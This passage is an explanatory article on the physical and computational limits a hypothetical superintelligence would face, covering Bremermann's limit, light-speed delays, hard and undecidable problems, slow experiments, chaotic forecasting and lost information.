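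Quantum physics also limits speed. Under Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The Bekenstein bound limits memory to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of one metre. Both limits are so far beyond any existing device that they are no help in predicting what engineers will build in the next century.

The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. Light travels ten centimetres during one cycle of a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second. A message to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds along the surface, or 200 million cycles. The parts of a superintelligence spread over the planet would therefore have to do most of their work separately and exchange results, rather than think as one fast mind.

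### Hard and undecidable problems

As with the courier's routes, there can be too many possibilities for any computer to check. Suppose the only way to find a key is to try all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ switches. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for a year, could try at most about 2²⁷⁴ combinations, which is too few to cover 300 switches.

But few practical problems require a blind search. The courier's problem of finding the shortest route belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard in the worst case, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one existed. Nobody has proved that the problems in this class are hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of a well-known conjecture that one such problem always takes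 exponential time. If a refutation held up, some calculations that now look infeasible might become easier.

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no amount of computing power can answer every case. One example is Turing's question of whether a program will ever stop, which also prevents AIXI from being computed. Many individual cases are still easy. In 2024 a group of researchers finished settling the question for every machine of a simple type with five internal states. But there is a machine with 748 states for which the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't settle whether it stops. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but these would leave other questions open, and it would have no proof that they were safe to adopt.

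### Experiments and forecasts

Much of science depends on waiting for real-world results. If a treatment is meant to add ten years to people's lives, a direct test takes at least ten years. A superintelligence could run many trials at once or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, but it would still need evidence that the sign was reliable, and some of that evidence would take years to appear. Genewein and colleagues suggest that simulations may not capture some systems, including living organisms, economies and the weather, well enough to avoid this wait.

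In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles in time $T_2$, a forecast whose starting error is $\epsilon$ stays within a tolerable error $\Delta$ for a time of:

$$t=T_2\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten times the period in which its errors double, since $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the gain is about twenty days. A millionfold improvement would add about forty. The real gain is probably smaller, because the smallest disturbances in the air grow fastest. No intelligence could predict in January whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon in July.

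A system whose long-term behavior is impossible to forecast may still be fairly easy to control, provided that someone can measure it often and act quickly. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall an hour from now, but a person who watches it and keeps moving the finger can hold it upright.

### Why the limits seldom settle practical questions

Genewein and colleagues point out that we can't easily use any of these limits to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. To apply a limit, we would have to know how much energy, computation or measurement the task requires, and nobody knows that for tasks like these.

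We know some feats are physically possible because living things already do them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought doesn't require a large power supply. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so physics allows a mammal's body to maintain itself for that long. These examples don't show how to build such a brain or make a human body last as long, or how many slow experiments it would take to find out.

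The clearest limits on what more computing power can achieve come from missing information. If a species of beetle died out before anyone collected a specimen, and no trace of its DNA survives, even a perfect reasoner could not work out its exact genome. It might be able to design a beetle that filled the same role in the forest, but whether that would count as restoring what was lost depends on what people want.
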